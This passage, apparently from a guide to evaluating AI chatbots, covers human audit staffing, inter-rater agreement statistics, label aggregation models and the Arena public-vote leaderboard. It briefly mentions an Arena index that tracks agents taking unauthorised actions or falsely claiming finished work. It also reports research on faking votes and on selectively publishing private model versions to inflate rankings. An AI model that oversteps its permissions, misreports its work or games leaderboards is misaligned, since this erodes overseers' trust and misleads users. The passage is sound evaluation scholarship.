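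Dividing outputs into groups by the model's confidence and sampling from each can improve the audit slightly, but it can also make the estimate worse if every group gets the same number of labels. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated this with GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions, of which 80.5% were correct. With 200 labels, the estimate of that percentage was typically off by 4.56 points when the groups got equal shares and by 2.46 when each group's share matched its size. A plain random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends more human ratings for the kinds of evaluation where the judge is a poor guide to what people would say, which makes sense once a pilot has shown which kinds those are.

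Some teams audit only at intervals. The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025), on a recommendation system, describes collecting new expert labels at each major version and retraining the judge if it has got worse. This costs less than a daily audit, but customers can start asking about something new between versions.

### How many people it takes

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the basic constraint. If *V* is the number of outputs to review in a period, *L* the reviewer time each one needs, and *C* the reviewer time available, then careful review is possible only if

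$$V \times L \le C$$

In this example with invented numbers, an airline's chatbot produces 5,000 outputs a day. The airline audits 100 at random and escalates 250 others. Three raters judge each of these 350 outputs, and each judgment takes four minutes. That is 350 × 3 × 4 = 4,200 minutes, or 70 hours, of work a day, which requires 12 people at six productive hours each.

The table compares ways to reduce the work. It assumes that raters give yes-or-no verdicts, the majority decides, each rater is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated.

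| Change | Hours a day | People | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 12 | 2.8% of verdicts are wrong |
| Add a third rater only when the first two disagree | 50.9 | 9 | None |
| Spend three minutes per judgment instead of four | 52.5 | 9 | Raters probably miss more |
| Drop the random audit | 50.0 | 9 | Nobody knows how many faults the rules miss |
| Escalate 125 outputs instead of 250 | 45.0 | 8 | Faults in the other 125 go unseen |
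| Use one rater per output | 23.3 | 4 | 10% of verdicts are wrong |

Using one rater saves the most, but it more than triples the share of wrong verdicts. The harm is greatest where faults are rare. If 5% of outputs are faulty, a single rater with this error rate will mark 14% as faulty, because false alarms among the good outputs outnumber the real faults. A majority of three raters will mark about 7.5%.

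The best way to save time is to call the third rater only when the first two disagree. When they agree, a third cannot change the majority, so every verdict stays the same and the airline saves 19 hours, though it no longer learns which outputs would have split the vote two to one. Label Studio describes a version called "2+1", in which an in-house team settles the disagreements. Dropping the random audit would save only about an hour more, and the airline would lose its one check on the rules.

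The assumption about mistakes is optimistic, because raters can share a false belief such as the 90-day rule. A machine can also outperform three ordinary raters. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a GPT-4o judge with human annotators on 522 summaries, using an expert auditor's labels as the standard. The judge did better than the majority vote of three human passes on almost every measure and was about 15 times faster. For a task like that, one expert may be better value than three annotators.

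Twelve people are also too few in practice, because 70 hours of work fill 97% of their 72 hours. If one rater in fifty judgments is a check item on top of the real work, the check items take another 1.4 hours. If one person is ill, the team falls 20 outputs further behind each day. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, give a formula for the average wait before work on an item starts:

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \frac{1+c^2}{2} \times s$$

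Here *ρ* is the share of capacity in use, *c* measures how much handling times vary (their standard deviation divided by their average), and *s* is the average time the whole team needs per item. The formula treats the team as one fast worker and assumes that items arrive at random. Each output needs 12 minutes of rating, so 12 people clear about one a minute. With *c* = 1, the average wait is 35 minutes, and a thirteenth person would cut it to about eight minutes.

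A 35-minute wait does little harm to an evaluation, but the pressure on raters may do more. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the efficient response to a crowded queue is to let more outputs through unchecked and spend less time on the rest. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that real reviewers behave similarly. When promotion left patent examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

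If the airline adopts the third-rater rule and keeps all 12 people, it can relieve this pressure or enlarge the audit. With the original 70 hours, it could audit 231 random outputs a day instead of 100. A larger audit would help because even if an audit of 100 outputs finds no faults, the fault rate could still be about 3%, or 150 faulty outputs a day.

People account for nearly all the cost. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports a cost of about $12 per 1,000 judgments for GPT-6 at low reasoning effort, so judging all 5,000 outputs would cost $60 a day. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) lists 218 hours of human evaluation at $10,528, or about $48 an hour. At that rate, the airline's 70 hours cost nearly $3,400 a day. A second judge on every output would pay for itself if it safely removed seven of the 250 escalations.

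Four minutes is a plausible time for rating a chatbot's reply, but checking an agent's work takes much longer. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two professional annotators each checked 20 runs by research agents, with about 155 actions and 286 claims per run. One pass through all 20 took 25 to 50 hours, or at least 75 minutes per run. If just 35 of the airline's 350 daily items were runs like these, having three raters check each one would take at least 131 hours of combined work a day. A team that evaluates agents therefore needs tools for finding the parts of a run worth reading.

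## Measuring disagreement and combining judgments

When several people rate the same reply, some will disagree. Before a team combines their labels into a verdict, it needs to know how much they disagree and why.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of items that two raters label the same way. Suppose two raters judge 100 chatbot replies. Both pass the same 85 and fail the same 5. They disagree on the other 10, with each rater passing 5 that the other fails. Their agreement is 90%.

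Each rater passed 90 replies, however, so they would have agreed on most of them without reading a word. If both had handed out their 90 passes at random, they would both have passed 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the replies and both failed 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for an agreement of 82%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts this chance agreement. With *P*ₒ for the observed agreement and *P*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

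$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.44$$

The two raters agreed on 90 of the 100 replies, but they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance. They therefore gained 8 of the 18 possible points above chance, which gives a kappa of 0.44. Each rater failed ten replies, but only five of these were the same, so when one rater finds a fault, the other finds it half the time. If the airline is running the test to find faulty replies, that 50% matters more than the 90%. If the raters had both passed 45 replies, both failed 45 and split on 10, agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80.

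The same thing happens with real data. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit to breed. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), yet kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues altered the data to split the 53 agreements into 27 "yes" and 26 "no" verdicts, with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

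The low kappa for the left eyes reflected real disagreement about which dogs to reject. Of the eight dogs that at least one vet rejected, both vets rejected only one. The rarity of failures does not explain the low value, because failures were about as rare among the right eyes, where the vets disagreed on only one of 58 and kappa was 0.91.

Kappa is still a poor measure of how good the raters are. Imagine two raters who are each right 95% of the time, whether the reply is good or bad, and whose mistakes are unrelated. Their kappa depends on the replies they happen to get:

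| Share of replies that are good | Percentage agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 90.5% | 0.61 |
| 98% | 90.5% | 0.25 |

In the last row, nearly three-quarters of each rater's "fail" labels are false alarms because there are so few real faults. A kappa of 0.25 describes those labels fairly, but the raters are no worse than before. Comparing kappas across test sets with different fault rates is therefore misleading. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* relays a related criticism, that kappa's correction for chance is calculated as if raters always guessed. Two specialists may both pass 90% of replies because 90% deserve to pass, but kappa still discounts the agreement expected from those pass rates as chance.

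The practical solution is to report several figures, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does by giving raw agreement beside the chance-corrected scores. Agreement on each label separately, such as the 50% on failures above, is even easier to interpret. A confidence interval also helps by showing how uncertain an estimate is. The kappa of 0.44 from 100 replies, for example, has a 95% interval of about 0.16 to 0.73. Mei and colleagues found that only 51% of the papers they read with more than one rater reported any agreement figure. Their own agreement on yes-or-no questions was 81%, with a kappa of 0.51.

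### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa needs the same two people to label every item, which rarely happens when software assigns the work automatically. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, works with any number of raters and with gaps in the data. It compares the observed disagreement *D*ₒ with the disagreement *D*ₑ expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

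For the 100 replies, *D*ₒ is 10%. *D*ₑ is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool of 200 (180 passes and 20 fails) differ, which is 2 × 180 × 20 / (200 × 199), or 18.1%. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.181 = 0.45.

Alpha, at 0.45, is close to kappa here but not identical, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, calls the two equivalent when two raters label everything. If the first rater had passed all ten disputed replies and the second had failed them all, kappa would rise to 0.46, even though the raters would then also differ in strictness. Alpha would stay at 0.45 because it ignores which rater gave which label.

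Alpha can also give more weight to some disagreements than others. *D*ₒ and *D*ₑ are then average distances between labels instead of shares. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses a version for scores from 1 to 5. With the usual squared distance, a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts as 1, and a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts as 16.

Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8. These cut-offs are conventions, and they are hard to reach when a label is rare. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), fewer than 14% of the labels in four sets of texts were positive. Raters agreed on more than 85% of all labels, but alpha was below 0.45 in all four sets. Each set had only 100 texts, so changing one label could change alpha a lot.

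### Majority vote and adjudication

The simplest way to combine labels is to take the most common one. In about 30% of the papers Mei and colleagues read, the researchers explained how they resolved disagreements. Majority vote was the most frequent method (38%), followed by averaging (24%) and reaching a consensus (17%).

Majority vote assumes that raters are equally reliable and make mistakes independently, as Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*. The method works well when both assumptions are roughly true, and anyone can check the result by counting the votes.

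In adjudication, a stronger reviewer can settle disputed items after reading the labels and the reasons for them, as in Meta's procedure, or the raters can discuss each item until they agree. This suits factual disputes, where a vote could overrule the one rater who noticed a false sentence that the other two skimmed past. In a discussion, however, the most senior or most confident person may prevail. The team should calculate kappa or alpha from the labels raters gave before they talked.

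### Giving better raters more weight

Suppose one rater is 95% accurate and two others are 60% accurate. The first fails a reply and the other two pass it, so a majority vote passes it. Assume that good and bad replies are equally common and that the raters' mistakes are unrelated. If the reply is good, the chance of getting these three labels is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. If it is bad, the chance is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the reply is good is

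$$\frac{0.018}{0.018 + 0.152} \approx 0.11$$

The first rater is almost certainly right. Eight of the weaker raters would all have to say "pass" to outweigh that one "fail". The starting odds also matter. If 90% of the chatbot's replies are good, the same three labels leave a 52% chance that this reply is good, so the team should probably send it to another rater.

A team rarely knows its raters' accuracy in advance. Check items give an estimate, but each one takes rating time and needs a trustworthy answer. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), Dawid and Skene introduced a method that estimates the true labels and every rater's error rates together, without check items. They were working on patient records, where the true answer to a question may never be available.

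It may seem impossible to measure accuracy without an answer key, but agreement between raters contains the information. Take the three raters above, and suppose that half the replies are good. The accurate rater agrees with each of the others on 59% of replies, while those two agree with each other on only 52%. If *a*₁₂ is the agreement between raters 1 and 2, and so on, the accuracy *p*₁ of the first rater satisfies

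$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1} = \frac{0.18 \times 0.18}{0.04} = 0.81$$

which gives *p*₁ = 0.95, as long as the rater does better than guessing.

The Dawid–Skene model is more general. It gives each rater a separate error rate for each true label, which distinguishes a strict rater from a careless one. If a rater fails half of all good replies but almost never passes a bad one, a "pass" from that rater is much stronger evidence than a "fail". Fitting the model starts with a rough estimate of the true labels, such as the share of raters who chose each one, and uses it to estimate the error rates. It then alternates between two steps.

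1. Use the current error rates to calculate the probability of each true label for every item.
2. Use those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates and how common each label is.

Write *T*ᵢ(*k*) for the probability that item *i* truly has label *k*, *π*ₖ for the share of items with that label, and *θ*ₘ(*j*|*k*) for the probability that rater *m* answers *j* when the truth is *k*. If *z*ᵢₘ is the label that rater *m* gave item *i*, the first step is

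$$T_i(k) \propto \pi_k \prod_m \theta_m(z_{im} \mid k)$$

and the second is

$$\theta_m(j \mid k) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,z_{im}=j} T_i(k)}{\sum_i T_i(k)}, \qquad \pi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i T_i(k)$$

where *N* is the number of items and the sums for a rater cover only the items that rater labelled. The 11% calculation above is an example of the first step. In the second, that reply counts as 0.11 of a good reply and 0.89 of a bad one, so the two raters who passed it are each charged with 0.89 of a mistake. The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

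*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the model over majority vote when raters make different kinds of error, but the model needs a lot of data. With 100 replies, the 52% agreement between the two weak raters has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, which makes the formula for *p*₁ useless. Ibrahim and colleagues also warn that the procedure can settle on a local optimum, so the starting guess matters. With three raters and a few hundred items, majority vote plus some check items is probably safer.

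### When raters share a mistake

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that raters' answers are independent once the true label is fixed. Suppose a reply is initially equally likely to be good or bad, and three raters who are each 90% accurate all pass it. Under the model, the chance that it is good is 99.9%. If the raters always make the same mistakes, however, their three labels provide no more information than one, and the chance is only 90%.

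Hard items are one reason why mistakes coincide. An extension called GLAD handles this by giving each item a difficulty as well as giving each rater an ability. The probability that rater *m* labels item *i* correctly becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_m \beta_i}}$$

where *α*ₘ is the rater's ability and a larger *β*ᵢ means an easier item. At *β*ᵢ = 0 even the best rater is guessing.

GLAD doesn't help with a shared false belief. Suppose three of the airline's staff believe in the 90-day refund rule and a fares specialist does not. Because the specialist keeps disagreeing with the other three on refund questions, the model estimates that the specialist is often wrong and gives their answers less weight on every other question as well. Majority vote would also get the refund questions wrong, but the other questions wouldn't be affected. Kappa and alpha don't reveal the error, since the three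 colleagues agree perfectly. The airline needs check items whose answers come from the written policy.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the problem in a panel of nine language models. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%, where independent mistakes would have produced less than one such item. The correlation *φ* between two judges' errors averaged 0.391. With *k* judges, the number of independent votes they are worth is

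$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

This is the sample-size correction for several raters per item, applied to a panel. The figure for people could be higher or lower, but colleagues with the same training are unlikely to be independent.

### Why raters disagree

A low kappa can result from careless raters, unclear instructions, or real differences of taste or value. Each cause calls for a different response, so the team has to look at the labels to find out which one applies.

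Careless raters contradict themselves, so a team can detect them by repeating some of their items after a week or two. Very easy check items also help. In the position paper *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) prefer such checks to removing raters who differ from the group, because removing them also excludes thoughtful dissenters. Agreement can also rise for bad reasons. James cites evidence that tight deadlines push raters towards superficial judgments, which may then match.

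Disagreements caused by the instructions cluster around particular kinds of item, such as replies containing "usually arranged before travel", and a ruling should end them. Raters also need to know the purpose of the task. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people either checked whether an outfit had certain features or decided whether it broke a dress code based on those features. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than that it had the features. If some of the airline's raters think a "fail" only flags a reply and others think it will shut the chatbot down, they may label the same reply differently. An "unsure" option with room for comments helps a team find such confusion early.

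Differences of taste or value persist even when the guideline is clear, and each rater is self-consistent. One customer finds "sorry for your loss" from a machine comforting and another finds it hollow. It is hard to predict which raters will hold which view. In hate speech research that Fleisig and colleagues cite, raters' race helped predict their labels, but gender and education did not. Raters' social media use and their opinion on whether toxic content is a problem helped a great deal. Recruiting a demographic cross-section is therefore worthwhile but may not capture the differences that matter for a given question.

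Some apparent labelling mistakes have other causes. Fleisig and colleagues mention Venezuelan image labellers whose apparent errors arose because some English words and their Spanish translations refer to slightly different sets of objects.

### Keeping the spread of opinion

Fleisig and colleagues argue that teams should often keep the range of labels instead of reducing it to one "true" answer. Their strongest argument is that majority vote removes the less popular opinion every time, so its errors don't cancel out. If the same 40% of customers dislike the chatbot's condolences in every reply, a large panel's majority will pass every reply, and the airline will report 100% approval even though only 60% of the individual labels were approvals.

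They also distinguish statistical bias, meaning deviation from the average rating, from prejudice. A rater far from the average may know more than the others about the people a message affects, in which case the average may reflect prejudice. Dawid–Skene cannot detect this because it assumes that a true label exists and treats consistent disagreement as error.

Even when raters disagree, the airline must decide whether to release the chatbot. Fleisig and colleagues accept that a single output is sometimes unavoidable, and they propose choosing the decision rule openly instead of defaulting to majority vote. For a question about the fare policy, the specialist's view should decide, and there is no reason to preserve the opinions of people who have misread the policy. For tone, the airline might require that at least 80% of customers find the replies acceptable, including at least 60% of every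 large group. Sometimes a better reply removes the conflict. If one rater wants warmth and another wants brevity, a short, kind message may satisfy both.

Cost is a more serious objection. If two of three raters like a reply, the share of all customers who would like it could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%. Three labels per reply can still show the average level of dissent across hundreds of replies, but identifying which replies divide people takes many more raters. Keeping the individual labels costs almost nothing, but paying for dozens of raters makes sense only for the few questions where the airline wants to measure customers' opinions.

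## Ranking models by public votes

Few teams can pay dozens of raters to judge every reply. Arena collects millions of judgments for free by letting anyone put a question to two AI models on its website and vote for the better answer. The site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena, then Arena. It is now the largest open pipeline of human judgments, and The Next Web reported in January 2026 that AI developers refer to its rankings before releases.

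### From prompt to vote

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two models without naming them. The visitor picks a winner, declares a tie or rejects both answers. The models' names appear only after the vote, according to the site's *How It Works*. If the visitor chose the models by name, the vote doesn't count towards the ranking.

Voters judge answers to their own questions, so they know what they wanted, whereas hired raters often have to guess. But each pair of answers normally gets only one vote, so nobody can measure inter-rater agreement or tell a careless vote from a considered one. Arena therefore filters votes in bulk, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records how. In July 2025 Arena tightened two filters. One limits how many votes count for the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. The other drops conversations where the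 visitor tried to find out which model was answering (under 4%). In September 2025 Arena also began excluding people whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

On 22 November 2026, Arena's main ranking, which covers text chat, had 9,241,799 votes and 427 models. Separate rankings cover web search, code, images, video and agents.

Arena, now a venture-backed company, raised $100 million in 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026. In October it raised $200 million more at a valuation of $3.1 billion, with Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures leading the round, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Voting is free, and Arena makes its money by selling evaluations. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) put this income at an annual rate of $100 million by June. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) describes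 the product as detailed performance analysis, based on the community's feedback, for AI developers and other businesses. Arena thus sells services to companies whose models it ranks, which is a good reason to want rules and data that outsiders can check, though it isn't evidence of bias. Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Arena ranks AI models using the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which accounts for the strength of their opponents. Ranking by win rate alone would make a model that mostly faced weak opponents look strong.

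The model follows from the assumption that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1. When this holds throughout, one can give every model a positive strength *π* so that the odds of *i* beating *j* are *π*ᵢ to *π*ⱼ. The probability is then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

Arena publishes ratings on a logarithmic scale familiar from chess, where a model with rating *R* has strength 10 to the power *R*/400. Substituting this and dividing top and bottom by *π*ᵢ gives

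$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

Predictions depend only on the difference between two models' ratings. Adding 50 points to every model's rating would not change any predictions, so a rating of 1,500 means nothing by itself.

| Rating gap | Win rate of the higher-rated model, ties left out | Votes needed to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 51.0% | about 19,300 |
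| 10 points | 51.4% | about 9,500 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | about 380 |
| 100 points | 64.0% | about 100 |

The last column uses the earlier sample-size formula with 80% power. It assumes that the two models are compared only with each other and that every vote has a winner.

In the November ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than Gemini 4 Argon. If those ratings are exact, voters who saw both would choose Carbon 51 times in 100. The models in third to tenth place were within 11 points of each other, so the highest and lowest of these eight would split votes about 51.6 to 48.4. A company choosing among the eight could reasonably decide by price.

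To find the ratings, software looks for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. Write *n*ᵢⱼ for the number of votes between models *i* and *j*, and *w*ᵢ for the total wins of model *i*, counting a tie as half a win. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives, for each model,

$$\sum_j n_{ij}\,P(i \text{ beats } j) = w_i$$

At the best fit, every model has won exactly as often as its rating predicts against the opponents it faced. The ratings can also compare two models that never faced each other. If A beats B in 64 of 100 votes and B beats C in 64 of 100, each gap is 100 points, so A is 200 points above C and should beat C 76% of the time.

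This prediction can fail. For example, C may specialize in code, beating A on programming questions but losing to B on everything else, and a single score per model can't represent that. Arena's separate rankings by subject help with this. The method also needs a chain of shared opponents linking every model to every other one.

The standard error of a model's rating is roughly 347/√*n* points after *n* votes against well-matched opponents. An average model on the text ranking has about 43,000 votes, which gives a 95% interval of about 3 points either way. A new model can join the ranking with 1,000 votes, which gives an interval of about 22 points either way, twice the distance between third and tenth place.

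Arena now shows this uncertainty as a range of possible ranks beside each model's position. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire intervals lie above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

If voters favour long answers with headings and bullet points, a developer can gain points without making its model any more capable. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group behind the site, introduced an adjustment called style control. It measures how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items, and adds these differences to the model:

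$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{\ln 10}{400}(R_i - R_j) + \sum_k \gamma_k x_k$$

Here *x*ₖ is the difference in feature *k*, such as length, and *γ*ₖ is the effect of that feature on votes. The software estimates the effects and the ratings together.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wordy chatbot wins 60% of its votes against a terse one, which would normally put it 70 points ahead. Suppose also that, judging from all the votes, an answer longer by this much would win 55% of the time if the two models were equally good. Adjusting for length then reduces the lead to about 36 points.

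The adjustment covers only the features on the list, so flattery, emojis and a confident tone can still win votes. It may also remove some real quality, because longer answers may cover more, like the longer memos that the lawyers preferred. Arena found that style had different effects on answers from web search, and in August 2025 it made the unadjusted model the default for that ranking.

The same technique can correct other biases. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into contests partway through, and in May it began counting the votes from these contests. Voters in them favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena added a term to the equation for each effect.

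### Private tests before release

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of Arena. It combines several sources covering 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 developers. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclose this.

Singh and colleagues objected mainly to the way unreleased models were tested. A developer could enter several versions under codenames, see how each one did, and publish only the best. This inflates the result, because the highest of many scores is usually partly due to luck. In a sample of battles collected between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs.

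How much it inflates the result is in dispute. One section of the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in its summary, but about 50 points from testing 20 in its text. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve, and that the researchers determined the answer by choosing the curve's width. LMArena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes clear that the simulated submissions were identical.

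A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for identical versions. With 3,000 votes each, their ratings would have a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest rating among 50 would on average be 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the best one is real and doesn't fade as new votes come in. Arena considers this a benefit because a good test should help developers find their best model. But a rival that enters only one version doesn't get the same help, and the chosen version may be better only at pleasing Arena's voters.

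Singh and colleagues also tested this by entering the same Cohere model twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly replied that the two confidence intervals overlap. A 17-point gap is ordinary noise at that sample size, but it is enough to move a model four places if its developer is allowed to keep the better score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that is less likely to be due to luck.

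Developers can tailor a model to win votes, as Meta did in April 2025 when it entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised for human preference. Arena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for inspection, added the public version of Maverick to the site, and said it was updating its rules.

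Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and let any developer enter as many versions as capacity permitted. It added that Cohere itself had tested nine in 2025. But in the same reply it promised to state explicitly that everyone could test several versions, which suggests that the old wording had left some developers unaware that they could.

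The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, are stricter in some respects. A developer that wants a published rating before general release must confirm in writing that the public model will be identical to the tested one. If a model was tested anonymously before release, Arena labels its score "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes. The policy doesn't specify how many are enough, though in its 2025 reply Arena had promised 2,000 for models with more than ten versions in testing. Fresh votes remove the luck in the earlier score only if they replace the old votes. Pooling 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones would leave three-fifths of it.

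Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and to limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Developers can still test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately and withdraw any versions they don't like.

### Unequal access to votes and prompts

Developers also learn from the data that Arena's visitors produce. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of this data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (those anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. Some companies had more models on the site, and Arena showed some models much more often than others. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles on some days, while the highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%.

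Arena answered that it shows the best models more often because visitors want to use them. It also objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. The figures differ mainly because the paper counts fully open-source models, at 8.9%, separately from open-weight ones. Together, the two groups come to 38.6%.

Since July 2025 Arena has given less weight to votes from pairings that appear often, so frequent appearances no longer distort the ratings, but they still give a model's developer more data. To measure the effect of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. GPT-4o then chose between each copy's answers and those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users. The copies' win rates were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% (the paper doesn't specify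 how it counted ties). Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, barely changed, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

As Arena pointed out, no person voted in that experiment, so it can't show how many rating points the data would add. It does show that a model can, without knowing more, get much better at answering the kind of question Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues also found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. LMArena argued that no model can prepare for each month's prompts because about 70% of them are fresh, but a developer can learn what kinds of answer win without predicting the exact questions.

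When Arena stops showing a model and visitors' questions then change, the model's rating still reflects the old questions. Singh and colleagues simulated four models while the mix of tasks shifted, and removing one halfway through changed the order of the other three. Reweighting old votes can't show how a retired model would do on today's questions, so comparisons across several years aren't very reliable. Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models while its code listed only 47 as retired, but it now keeps a public list of retired models.

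### Manipulation and close races

People have a reason to fake votes on a public site when a high rank helps sell a product. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested this risk in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, using an offline simulation of Arena without its defences. Roughly a thousand dishonest votes were enough to change the ranking. Hiding the models' names did little to prevent this, because attackers can often identify a model from its answers.

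The study doesn't show that anyone has done this on the real site. Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people can vote, and software to detect malicious users. Its developers worked with the researchers to add further defences, including logins, which the researchers' analysis suggests make an attack much more expensive. The filter for arbitrary voting patterns came later. Outsiders can't easily tell how well these measures work, and Arena has good reason not to publish the details.

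Honest votes can also leave first place uncertain. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. On Chatbot Arena, removing 0.003% of the votes was enough. The same share of November's text votes would be about 277, although the number needed to change that ranking may be quite different.

This is a worst case, because the method picks the votes that matter most. Losing 0.003% of votes at random would rarely have any effect. The finding mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied. Rankings from MT-bench were more robust, and the study suggests this is likely because it used expert raters and carefully written prompts. Wide gaps between models would also make a ranking robust, whoever voted. Replacing people with an automated judge did not consistently improve robustness.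 Arena's published range of ranks is a reasonable response to near ties, provided that people read it.

### Preference is not accuracy

A high Arena rating means that many people, asking whatever they liked, preferred a model's answers to its rivals' answers. These voters are not a cross-section of the public. Arena classifies a third of its text votes as software and IT, and Singh and colleagues mention a released set of 33,000 conversations that has dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

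Voters usually do not check facts either. Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer included an invented quotation from *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge sells expert ratings, so it benefits from making public votes look bad, and its disagreements could include matters of taste as well as errors. The 52% figure is therefore weak evidence, but Arena's own data suggest the same thing.

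In July 2026 Arena added an optional ranking that takes factual accuracy into account. Software extracts the claims in each answer that can be checked on the web, and search agents estimate the probability that each is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins an additional contest, which by default has a weight of 25% beside the human votes. An answer doesn't lose for making no claims, so a model could be perfectly factual without saying anything useful. The human votes are meant to keep such a model from reaching the top.

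Arena has checked more than 1.3 million claims from text chats and rates 87% of them as true. An average answer contains five claims, so there are about two false claims for every three answers. Preference and accuracy were positively but weakly correlated across models, and Arena calls the two "largely orthogonal". Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as accuracy counted for more. OpenAI's models generally rose or held steady, Anthropic's and Google's fell or held steady, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell sharply.

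These accuracy scores come from automated judges, which make errors too. Averaging also gives every claim equal weight. A reply with nine true statements about an airline and one false promise of a refund scores 90%, even though the customer will act on the false promise.

Arena has since moved further from relying on votes alone. Its Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, ranks agents by how often they take unauthorised actions, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished work.

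The airline can use the public ranking to draw up a shortlist. A model far down the list will probably annoy customers, but a ten-point difference near the top should barely affect the choice. The ranking doesn't show which model will describe the bereavement fare correctly, because Arena's voters have never seen the fare policy, and many of them would probably have voted for the chatbot that wrongly told Jake Moffatt he had 90 days to apply for the fare.

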